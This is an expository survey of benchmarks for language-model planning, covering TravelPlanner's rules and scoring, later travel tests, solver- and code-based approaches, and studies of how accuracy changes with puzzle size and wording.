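TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests: 45 for training, 180 for validation (trying out a method during development) and 1,000 for the final test. Three-day trips visit one city, five-day trips visit two and seven-day trips visit three. Twenty graduate students together wrote one plan for each request, so every request has at least one solution. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because a generous budget would allow too many solutions.

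TravelPlanner uses GPT-4 Turbo to convert a model's written plan into a standard format, and a checker then accepts any plan that obeys its rules. Because the checker doesn't compare the answer with a student's reference plan, it avoids the faults of NATURAL PLAN's exact-match scoring.

### One request and its rules

In one request, three people want to travel from Daytona Beach to Atlanta from March 2 to March 4, 2022. They have $2,100, need lodging that allows children under 10, want entire rooms to themselves and can't fly. The checker applies 12 rules:

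| Rule | What it requires on this trip |
|---|---|
| Budget | The trip costs no more than $2,100 |
| Room rule | The lodging allows children under 10 |
| Room type | The travelers get entire rooms |
| Transportation | No flights |
| Within the database | Every place in the plan exists in the database |
| Complete information | No important gaps, such as a night without lodging |
| Current city | Each day's activities are in the city where the travelers are |
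| Reasonable route | The trip goes to Atlanta and returns to Daytona Beach |
| Varied restaurants | No restaurant appears twice |
| Varied attractions | No attraction appears twice |
| Consistent transportation | The travelers don't drive their own car one way and take a taxi back |
| Minimum stay | The lodging accepts guests for two nights |

The first four are hard constraints, which travelers state in their requests. The other eight are what Xie and colleagues call commonsense constraints, which travelers don't state. A thirteenth rule, about cuisine, applies only if the request names a cuisine. Each request has one to four hard constraints, so a plan must satisfy 9 to 12 rules.

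One model, which had all the necessary data in its prompt, booked the "Brooklyn Home" for this family. The home bans children under 10 and requires a stay of at least three nights, but the trip has only two. Either mistake is enough to fail the plan. The "commonsense" label is broad enough to include the minimum-stay rule, which nobody could know without reading the home's record.

### Why plans that pass most rules still fail

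Xie and colleagues report four kinds of measure, which later tests such as *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reuse:

- **Delivery rate** is the share of requests for which the agent produces any plan within 30 steps.
- **Micro pass rate** is the share of individual rules that plans pass, pooled over all plans.
- **Macro pass rate** is the share of plans that pass every rule of one kind, commonsense or hard.
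- **Final pass rate** is the share of plans that pass every rule of both kinds.

Suppose one plan passes all eight commonsense rules and another passes six. The micro pass rate is 14 out of 16, or 87.5 percent, but the macro pass rate is 50 percent.

The chance of passing every rule falls quickly as rules are added. If a plan had a 90 percent chance of passing each rule, independently of the others, it would have about a 39 percent chance of passing 9 rules, 28 percent for 12, and 25 percent for 13. For nine in ten plans to pass all 13 rules, the chance of passing each one would have to be about 99.2 percent.

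Real plans show the same effect, though the rules vary in difficulty and are not independent. On the easy test requests, which have nine rules, GPT-4 Turbo passed an average of 76 percent of the rules when it had all the data in its prompt, but only 8.0 percent of its plans passed all nine. If the rules were independent, multiplying their separate pass rates would predict 4.9 percent, so the mistakes were somewhat concentrated in the same plans.

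Most of the failures came from two rules. GPT-4 Turbo met the budget in 37.4 percent of these plans and the minimum stay in 37.4 percent. If it had always met both, the product of all nine pass rates would be about 35 percent. A low final pass rate can therefore come from trouble with one or two rules as well as from a general inability to handle many constraints.

### The first scores

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo produced a correct plan for 0.6 percent of the test requests when it had to gather the data itself, and the four other models produced none. With the data in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached 4.4 percent, so gathering the data was only part of the difficulty.

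Xie and colleagues also tried a simple program that always picked the cheapest transportation, restaurant and lodging. None of its plans passed every commonsense rule, perhaps because it kept choosing the same cheapest restaurant. But 31.8 percent of its plans met all the hard constraints, compared with 23.1 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's plans when the model was given the data.

Some failures began with a bad search. On the Syracuse trip, the agent looked for flights in March 2023, although the request gave dates in 2022 and the database only has flights from that year. It found nothing, repeated the mistake and then invented a flight numbered F1234567.

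Other failures look more like the failure to backtrack in Countdown. An agent with a $3,000 budget for a solo trip from Detroit to San Diego planned three days that cost $3,247. It changed meals on the last day, which saved $31, and accepted the remaining overrun. The first day, including the flight, cost $1,412, but the agent treated the flight and lodging as fixed and never reconsidered them.

### Rules that travelers don't state

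Some of the commonsense rules are hard to dispute. For example, one agent planning a trip from Tulsa to Houston booked an 8:20 a.m. flight home, then scheduled a museum visit and lunch in Houston for the same day.

Other rules are less obvious. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, complain that the checker fails a plan for returning to a favorite restaurant or eating at the airport, both of which real travelers do. Their system divides the work among several copies of GPT-4. Warning it about these rules raised its final pass rate on the 308 three-day test trips from 22.40 to 42.68 percent.

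The gain came entirely from better compliance with the checker's unstated commonsense rules. The share of plans that passed all of these rules rose from 29.55 to 50.00 percent, while the share that met every hard constraint the travelers stated fell slightly, from 46.10 to 45.12 percent.

Training on the task can have a similar effect. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports results for three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models were prompted, 0.0 percent of their plans passed, and after the best training method about 32 percent did. The share of plans that passed every commonsense rule rose from zero to between 42 and 46 percent, while the share that met every hard constraint stayed at about 50 percent.

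Katz and colleagues object that travel planning is too loosely defined for rigorous scoring, and they are partly right here. A program can apply fixed rules exactly, but someone has to decide which rules a vague request implies. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people's ideas of common sense differ and that the rules reflect the team's own consensus.

Testing unstated rules makes sense, as with the day count in NATURAL PLAN, because real requests leave rules out, and an assistant that had to be told not to plan sightseeing after the flight home would be of little use. But this doesn't justify every rule on the list. Planning sightseeing after the flight home and repeating a restaurant count equally in the final pass rate, although only the first is clearly a mistake. Reporting separate scores for the disputed rules would answer much of the objection.

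### Later results on TravelPlanner

Final pass rates on the 1,000 test requests have risen a long way since 2024. *ATLAS* (2025) uses several cooperating agents, one of which manages the constraints, and needs no training on the task. For *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning on the 45 training requests, and trained the same model with an earlier method, DeepTravel, for comparison.

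| System | Model | Trained on TravelPlanner | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' agent | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.6% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 35.0% |
| DeepTravel, run by Bui and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 43.98% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52.65% |

In HiMAP-Travel, the model divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each. Copies of the model then plan the days in parallel, while an ordinary program tracks spending and rejects any choice that exceeds the budget or repeats a restaurant. Without this program, the score on the validation requests drops from 52.78 to 43.2 percent.

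Bui and colleagues argue that an agent that plans a trip day by day loses track of the budget as its text grows. On five-day trips, their sequential agent was within budget on 98 percent of first days but only 42 percent of fifth days. HiMAP-Travel was within budget on 91 percent of fifth days. Part of the sequential agent's decline is unavoidable, because overspending on the second day also makes the running total more likely to exceed the budget on every later day.

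Two other systems have higher scores, but these come from the 180 validation requests. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1 percent with GPT-4o and allows up to eight rounds of refinement per plan. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6 percent with GPT-4o and no training. These scores can't be ranked directly against the table, since ATLAS scored 44.4 percent on validation and 35.0 percent on the test.

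In Jeong and colleagues' system, a program removes every option that would break one of the checker's rules, and the model picks each flight, place to stay and so on from what is left. Even so, about a third of the plans fail. An expensive early choice can leave no affordable lodging later, and the system can retry the current choice but can't undo earlier ones.

Systems that translate the request into formal constraints for a solver raise different questions, which the next section covers.

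### DeepPlanning and WorldTravel

In early 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba released *DeepPlanning*, which has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. Its travel plans give times to the minute and include local transportation and an itemized budget, while TravelPlanner plans only assign activities to days.

The researchers built each task backward from a solution. They started with a route and dates, added the traveler's requirements, and then added obstacles that an agent can discover only by searching, such as a closed attraction or a flight with two seats left. Finally, they adjusted the database so that only one best solution remained.

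The checker groups 21 commonsense checks into eight equally weighted categories, such as opening hours and correct costs. A separate requirements score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveler's requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score averages the commonsense and requirements scores, and a plan counts as fully correct only if both are perfect.

*WorldTravel* (2026), from ByteDance and collaborators, has 150 tasks set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Agents search more than 2,000 imitation web pages for bookings, menus and travel times. A task has 10 to 23 constraints, most of them about timing. If activity *i* finishes at time *fᵢ*, the next activity *j* can start at *sⱼ* only if

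*sⱼ* ≥ *fᵢ* + *τᵢⱼ* + *δⱼ*

where *τᵢⱼ* is the travel time and *δⱼ* is the time needed for queues or security. A museum visit that ends at 12:30, a 20-minute trip and a 15-minute buffer rule out a 13:00 tour. If the next tour is at 15:00, everything after it moves too. The researchers blocked some time slots on purpose, often until only one itinerary worked.

The table shows four models evaluated on both tests. WorldTravel counts a plan as feasible if it meets all the timing constraints, even if it has the wrong price or hotel.

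| Model | DeepPlanning travel, composite score | DeepPlanning travel, fully correct | WorldTravel, feasible from text | WorldTravel, feasible from screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0% | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7% | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 7.6% | 10.00% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.8 | 0.7% | 14.67% | 8.00% |

These models date from late 2025 and are no longer the strongest, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Long reasoning made a large difference on DeepPlanning, where GPT-5.2 got 35.0 percent of its travel plans fully right at its high reasoning setting, making about 224 tool calls per task, and 0.4 percent with reasoning switched off.

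Composite scores are higher than the share of fully correct plans mostly because a fully correct plan must pass every check, so the failure rates compound. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5 percent of the eight commonsense categories and met all the traveler's requirements in 83.3 percent of plans. If the results on each check were independent, 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31 percent, of its plans would be fully correct, which is close to the actual 35.0 percent.

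Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel plans from Claude Opus 4.5, many of which had several faults. The most common fault, with 101 cases, was making decisions that didn't fit together, such as scheduling overlapping activities. This category also includes visiting too many restaurants of the same type, which is as much a matter of taste as of planning. The second most common, with 86 cases, was ignoring a condition the traveler hadn't stated, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left.

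On WorldTravel, models most often failed on booking slots and opening hours. In one example, the model scheduled a museum visit for the morning, although the museum offered tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00.

The models' average feasibility rate on WorldTravel fell from 36.3 percent on tasks with six or seven timing constraints to 18.3 percent with eight or nine and 3.4 percent with ten or eleven. The paper interprets this as a limit at about ten constraints. If each constraint had the same independent chance of being met, the rate would have fallen only to roughly 27 and then 20 percent, so each constraint also seems to get harder to meet as a day fills up. The limit varies by model, and GPT-5.2 still solved 13.5 percent of the tasks with ten or eleven constraints.

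### Facts, intentions and constraints in one score

To succeed in any of these tests, a model must gather the facts, work out what the traveler wants and satisfy all the constraints at once. The final pass rate measures these skills in combination, so only additional experiments can show how well a model does at each.

WorldTravel includes two such experiments. In the first, agents received the same information as text or as screenshots of web pages. GPT-5.2 scored 13 points lower with screenshots, so reading the pages was a substantial obstacle in itself. The second used the 30 tasks with the most fixed booking times and gave the models every opening hour, booking slot and travel time in a structured list. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 both with and without the list, so its difficulty on those tasks was fitting the day together rather than finding the facts. People solved about 78 percent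 of a sample of 30 tasks, so they could probably have solved many of the tasks GPT-5.2 failed.

TravelPlanner's final pass rate can't make this distinction for an individual plan. An agent that finds every fact and stays within budget but schedules the same restaurant twice scores zero, as does one that invents its flights.

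## When the model writes a solver instead of searching

A model can also solve these puzzles by writing the rules in a form that an ordinary program can use and letting that program do the search. In 2024 this approach solved every solvable Game of 24 puzzle in the standard set and more than 90 percent of TravelPlanner's trips, while models answering directly solved few of either. Scores from this approach mostly measure how well the model translates the rules and programs.

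### A Countdown solver in three pieces

A search program for Countdown needs a function that lists the states one move away, a test for the goal, and a loop that keeps trying states:

```
next_states(numbers):
    for each pair of positions i, j:
        a, b = numbers[i], numbers[j]
        rest = numbers without positions i and j
        for r in [a+b, a-b, b-a, a*b, a/b, b/a]:   # skip division by zero
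            output rest + [r]

is_goal(numbers, target):
    return length(numbers) == 1 and |numbers[0] - target| < 0.001

solve(numbers, target):
    to_try = [numbers]
    while to_try is not empty:
        state = remove the last item from to_try
        if is_goal(state, target): return state
        add next_states(state) to the end of to_try
    return "no solution"
```

Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, the first function lists 36 states, including {3, 4, 5}. The loop always takes the newest state, which makes the search depth-first. When a branch runs out, the newest state left on the list is an untried alternative from higher up, so the search backtracks without any special instruction. A full version would also record the moves. The goal test allows a small tolerance because computers round fractions like 8/3, so an exact comparison could miss 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

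Only the first two functions depend on the game. The loop is the same for any search problem, so a model only has to write the functions.

### Thought of Search

In *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, write the next-state function and the goal test for the Game of 24. In the exchange they print, the first goal test checked only whether the first number in the state was 24, so it would have accepted {24, 1}, which still has a number to use. A person asked how many numbers a goal state contains, and the model corrected the test. Over five repetitions, the next-state function took two exchanges on average.

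The researchers put each of the five versions into a simple breadth-first search and ran it on all 1,362 puzzles in the set that Yao and colleagues had used. The whole set took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as GPT-4 needed to answer one query. Every version solved 1,361 puzzles and reported that the last had no solution. (The website behind the set lists only solvable puzzles, so this one is probably a copying error.)

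By the same researchers' count, Tree of Thoughts needs up to 60 model calls per puzzle, 15 to propose moves and 45 to rate the results. That is about 82,000 calls for the whole set, to search trees with at most 4,573 states each. The gap in calls widens with every new puzzle, because the model writes the solver's code only once. The published version of the paper, *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), extends the method to four search problems and reports 100 percent accuracy on all of them with a few calls each.

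The method can also offer guarantees that a model searching in text can't. A next-state function is sound if it lists only legal moves and complete if it lists all of them. A goal test is sound if it accepts only correct states and complete if it accepts all of them. If both functions are sound, every solution the search returns is correct. If they are also complete, the search will find a solution whenever one exists, given enough time and memory, and if it finishes without finding one, the puzzle is impossible. By contrast, OpenAI's o1 often labeled solvable Game of 24 puzzles as unsolvable.

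### AutoToS: tests in place of a person

Thought of Search needs someone who can read the code and spot the mistakes. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, replaces that person with automatic tests in a method called AutoToS. For the Game of 24, the goal test has to accept {24} and reject {24, 1}. The next-state function has to include 24, 2 and −2 among the results of {6, 4}, and every new state has to be one number shorter than the state before it. When a test fails, a program sends the failing case back to the model and asks for a corrected function.

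Testing showed that GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 sometimes wrote functions that removed every copy of the two numbers just used. From {1, 1, 4, 6}, adding 1 and 4 then leaves {6, 5} instead of {1, 6, 5}, because both 1s are removed. The original *Stream of Search* code, written by people, had the same error.

All five models that Cao and colleagues report on ended up with code that solved every Game of 24 puzzle in every trial. GPT-4o needed an average of 3.4 calls and GPT-4o-mini 8.8, including the two calls that request the functions in the first place. GPT-4 had needed 2.2 with a person giving the feedback. (VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive* credits the 2.2 to AutoToS, but it belongs to the earlier method.)

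Passing the tests doesn't prove the code is right. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, code from Llama 3.1 405B that passed every test solved only 73 percent of the instances on average. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that tests can't cover every case, so they also check each solution separately.

Katz and colleagues then adapted AutoToS to Countdown. All three models they tested produced working code in each of five attempts, with DeepSeek V3 averaging 3.8 calls, Llama 3.1 405B 3.4 and Qwen 2.5 4.2. The code then ran on 100 puzzles of every size from 4 to 50 numbers without another call to a model. Every solution it returned was valid, and it failed only when it ran out of memory, which happened at the middle sizes.

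With Tree of Thoughts, the same models solved at most 40 percent of the fresh four-number puzzles, but the code they wrote solved puzzles of that size easily. The models are the same in both cases, so their ability to plan can't explain the difference.

### Turning a trip into constraints

Countdown's rules never change, so one program can solve every puzzle. In TravelPlanner, each request has its own budget, dates and preferences, so the model has to translate each one into constraints for the solver.

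Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, translate requests for an SMT solver. This is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetical statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist. The model first writes out the steps of the translation in English and then turns each step into code. For a five-day trip to two cities, with days numbered from 0, the statements about the three travel days are:

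- the first travel day = 0
- the last travel day = 4
- first < second < last

The solver can then move the second journey to day 1, 2 or 3 to fit the flights, hotels and budget. The agent in the last section lacked this freedom when it overspent on the first day and never reconsidered.

With Claude 3 Opus, the system passed 93.9 percent of the 1,000 test requests, and with GPT-4 it passed 90.2 percent. GPT-4 on its own passed 4.4 percent with all the data in its prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, passed 10.0 percent of the validation requests on its own. The solver took 38 seconds on average for the validation requests it solved, and about 1.3 percent of all requests hit the 30-minute limit.

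However, the researchers did much of the translation in advance. They wrote three worked examples in nine parts, with matching code for almost every step, and refined the prompts on TravelPlanner's training requests. So the 93.9 percent partly reflects their understanding of TravelPlanner's rules. The method also worked on four other tasks, including delivery routes and warehouse work, when the prompt contained one travel example and a short description of the new problem. GPT-4o found the best solution in 72 to 100 percent of those cases, though each task had only 25.

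The solver can also identify which constraints conflict when a request is impossible. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips and had the model suggest changes to simulated travelers, some of whom refused to give up their budget or airline. The system reached a workable trip within 20 rounds in 81.6 percent of cases. When the model had no solver and had to propose all its changes at once, it succeeded in 25.2 percent of cases.

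### Proposing plans and checking them

A program can also check plans without searching for them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a setup in which the model proposes a plan and "critics", mostly ordinary programs, test it. Gundawar and colleagues used this setup for the trips in the NATURAL PLAN section. One critic checks the format, others check the constraints, and a controller combines their feedback into a new prompt. The process repeats for up to ten rounds.

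Every plan that leaves the loop satisfies the critics, so the system is sound if the critics are. It isn't complete, because it can only find plans that the model proposes. On the 180 TravelPlanner validation requests, with all the data in the prompt, the loop raised GPT-4o from 8.3 to 23.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.4 to 25.0 percent. On a disguised version of Blocksworld, it reached only about 10 percent. On the same TravelPlanner requests, Hao and colleagues report 65 percent for the loop with o1-preview and 93.3 percent for their own system with GPT-4. A solver helps more than a checker because it also does the search.

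The critics in these tests were the benchmarks' own grading code. This makes TravelPlanner easier because the feedback identifies which unstated rules the model broke. GPT-4 Turbo could write comparable critics after small corrections, but only when the prompt described what each critic should check.

### Long action sequences and trips

Planning programs usually take their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. In the Countdown version that Katz and colleagues wrote by hand, the "add" action requires two different numbers that are still available. Its effect is to add the second number to the first and mark the second as used.

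La Malfa and colleagues had models write the PDDL themselves, with up to four rounds of repair, and passed it to a planning program. They tested this on classical problems that need long sequences of actions, such as moving crates between depots or delivering packages by truck and plane:

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
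| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores but not Gemini's. On trips, however, it helped neither model, leaving GPT-5.4 below 6 percent and Gemini at about 98 percent. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that translation helps much less with constraint satisfaction than with long plans. But Gemini's translated trips were almost all correct, so PDDL can evidently express trips, and GPT-5.4's failures again seem to come from the day count.

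A solver can't correct a misreading of that kind. If the description combines the wrong day count with the trip's length, the planner will report that no plan exists, which at least hints that something is wrong. If the model drops the length from the description to get a plan, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem.

Translation can also lower accuracy. Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78 percent of hard Sokoban puzzles on its own but 20 percent when it translated them into PDDL, while GPT-5-mini improved from about 13 to 34 percent with translation.

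### Models that solve better than they translate

The most systematic comparison of the two approaches is by Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They used 100 puzzles from each of NATURAL PLAN's three tasks and 100 logic grid puzzles, in which the player works out from clues who owns what. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two others (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B) each did three things with every puzzle:

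- answer it directly
- write a Python program that solves it
- write a program that describes it to Z3, the SMT solver that Hao and colleagues also used

The prompt showed the answer format but no worked translation. A model could revise its program up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan. For the NATURAL PLAN tasks, the researchers wrote out every constraint and accepted any plan that satisfied them all.

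Direct answers beat programs in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and task, and in 4 of the 8 combinations for the other models. The total is 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives 15. Direct answers consistently did better on trip planning. Z3 is built for such problems, but plain Python did better in 15 of the 24 combinations, perhaps because models have seen far more Python.

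Writing programs also did not reduce the drop in accuracy on large puzzles. In 10 of 12 combinations, the Python programs solved less than half as many puzzles in the most constrained fifth as in the least constrained fifth. Every constraint is another chance to make a mistake in translation, and small error rates compound, as they do with TravelPlanner's rules. This happens even though the description grows only in proportion to the puzzle, while the search can grow exponentially.

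The errors fit this explanation. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 faulty programs from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand, and most included a constraint but got it wrong, such as writing 9:16 where the puzzle had 9:18. Such mistakes made up 95 percent of Qwen3's errors. Revision fixed most crashes and many cases of "no plan", but a program that returns a wrong plan gives no error message, so nothing prompts the model to correct it.

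These results are consistent with the 93.9 percent on TravelPlanner, because Hao and colleagues supplied tested examples of how to express each type of constraint, while Amonkar and colleagues had the models start from scratch. AutoToS code is tested once and then reused for every puzzle, whereas here the models wrote a new, untested program for each one.

Some of the programs didn't search at all. The researchers read 160 reasoning texts and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's, and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's, were mainly about the code. In the rest, the model tried to solve the puzzle itself, and sometimes it then wrote a program that only printed its answer. A correct answer from such a program counts as a success for translation, although the model did the search.

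### What a score with tools measures

If a model can run code, its Countdown score mostly shows whether it can write a short search program. Even 2024 models could do this, and a Countdown solver is a common programming exercise, so a model may be recalling one it has seen. The score then shows almost nothing about the model's own lookahead or backtracking, and larger puzzles test the computer's memory and the time limit. Trip-planning scores with a solver are more informative, but they mainly measure how accurately the model reads a request. Without tools, the score depends on the model's own search, its arithmetic and its reading of the rules.

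There is a good case for caring more about the score with tools. A traveler wants a trip that works and has no reason to care which program found it. A solver costs less and is more reliable than thousands of model calls, and Katz told VentureBeat that the approach uses language models only "where needed". People also use computers for problems with thousands of combinations, and few would take this as a sign that they can't plan.

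The case for testing without tools is that a solver needs exact rules, and much planning involves goals and consequences that nobody has written down precisely. In those cases the model has to plan ahead itself. For a related reason, Bernier and colleagues gave their models no solver on the power-grid task. They accept that solvers often raise accuracy, but they wanted to know whether the model itself can reason through the constraints from start to finish.

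The score without tools is the relevant measure of whether a language model can search and plan, and a high score with tools can't replace it. But a poor score without tools is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to a traveler when it has a solver. Running the same puzzles with and without tools takes little extra work and shows how much the solver contributes to the result.

A published score should come with the details needed to interpret it. The most important is whether the model could run code, and with which libraries, because access to Z3 or a ready-made planner removes most of the programming as well as the search. The report should also say whether the model wrote one program for the whole test or a new one for each puzzle, and how many calls, revisions and minutes of computing it had. It should state who wrote the examples and tests, and whether any feedback came from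 the grading code. If the model had a code tool but wasn't required to use it, the report should give the share of answers in which a program did the searching, since a single percentage may otherwise mix the ability to search with the ability to write a solver.

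## Do scores carry over to other sizes, wordings and puzzles?

When a model solves 60 percent of four-number Countdown puzzles, we can call that planning only if we expect it to also handle longer problems, the same problem in different words, and other kinds of problem. Researchers have tested each of these expectations, mostly on puzzles other than Countdown.

### Accuracy on larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be increased one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of *n* checkers along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors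 and their *n* agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocksworld.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) and solved almost nothing with eight (255 moves). The models wrote more reasoning text as the puzzles grew, then less once the puzzles became too hard, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack problem-solving abilities that generalize.

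Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where the scoring program counted every answer to puzzles with six or more pairs as a failure, even though that many pairs can never get across with a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those sizes, but they point out that the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

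Lawsen's second objection was about output length. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the models' 64,000-token limit. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replies that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the model had made a mistake rather than cut a correct answer short.

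Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at about eight disks and above. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They usually made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing.

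On River Crossing, however, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles are long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across in turn without separating any actor from their agent. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where the pairs have to split up and few sequences work. As with Countdown, very large puzzles aren't always harder.

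Small errors also compound over a long solution, as they do with TravelPlanner's rules. A model that gets each Hanoi move right 99 percent of the time will solve 73 percent of five-disk puzzles but only 8 percent of eight-disk puzzles. But this explains only part of Claude's drop. If it solved 95 percent of five-disk puzzles and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve about two thirds of eight-disk puzzles. Its moves must therefore have become less reliable as the stack grew.

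Later models do better on Hanoi. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73 percent of a range of Hanoi puzzles on its own and 91 percent when it translated them for a planning program. They present this as contradicting Shojaee and colleagues, but a score averaged over sizes doesn't show whether accuracy still collapses at some larger size.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

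Hanoi hardly tests search, because a simple rule gives the next move at every point. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had found that putting the solution method for Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt didn't help. Both results suggest that the models knew what to do but failed to carry it out.

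*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives every move to a separate model call and takes a vote among several answers. The system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

The same approach fails on Checker Jumping, and Pushkin and Abbé (2026) explain why in *LEAD*. They put the winning strategy in the prompt, banned tools and measured how often models got each move right. On Hanoi, errors were rare at every step, so voting removed them. On Checker Jumping, most steps were nearly error-free, but models got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting can't correct a step when most of the votes are wrong.

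A single hard step can be enough to make a model fail. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that had 14 checkers of each color, none that had 15, and 96 percent of those that had 16. The hard steps also differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest points of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy uses lookahead. When the votes disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the program takes a vote on the move that the sequences share. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 15 checkers and 80 percent of those with 17, which take 323 moves. At 13 checkers, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0 to 76 percent. Lookahead helped the models even though the prompt already told them how to choose each move.

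### The same puzzle in different words

If a model solves a problem by reasoning about its structure, changing the story around it should make little difference. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested this with three well-known optimization problems. In graph coloring, the goal is to use as few colors as possible while giving connected points different colors. In the knapsack problem, it is to choose items with the highest total value that fit a weight limit. In the traveling salesman problem, it is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

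Each instance appears in textbook language, in three everyday "costumes" and in an inverted form. One graph-coloring puzzle has four points, with connections between 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. In one costume, the points are students, the connections are friendships, and a teacher wants as few groups as possible with no two friends together. Both versions have the same answer, which groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The inverted version forbids the same color for points that are not connected. It also connects only the pairs that were unconnected before, so the old answer is still correct.

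The table shows the share of puzzles solved optimally, out of 150 of each kind. GPT-4o saw one worked example, and DeepSeek-R1 saw none.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Costumes | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 55.3% | 0.7% |
| Graph coloring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 38.0% |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 62.4% | 67.3% |
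| Traveling salesman | GPT-4o | 37.3% | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| Traveling salesman | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 22.7% | 28.0% |

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on what they saw in training. The inverted coloring scores, which look like the strongest evidence, have another possible cause. The prompt lists the connected pairs, but the inverted rule applies to the pairs missing from the list, so the model has to work those out first. The costumes are a cleaner test because they change only the story. With them, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3 points lower on coloring, the same on knapsack and 12 points lower on the traveling salesman problem.

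A program that colors the most connected points first and never revises a choice solved 98 percent of the textbook coloring puzzles. GPT-4o solved 60 percent, which is weak evidence of search because a program that doesn't search did much better. On a second set of puzzles, which this program fails to solve, GPT-4o's score fell to 25 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 still solved 98 percent.

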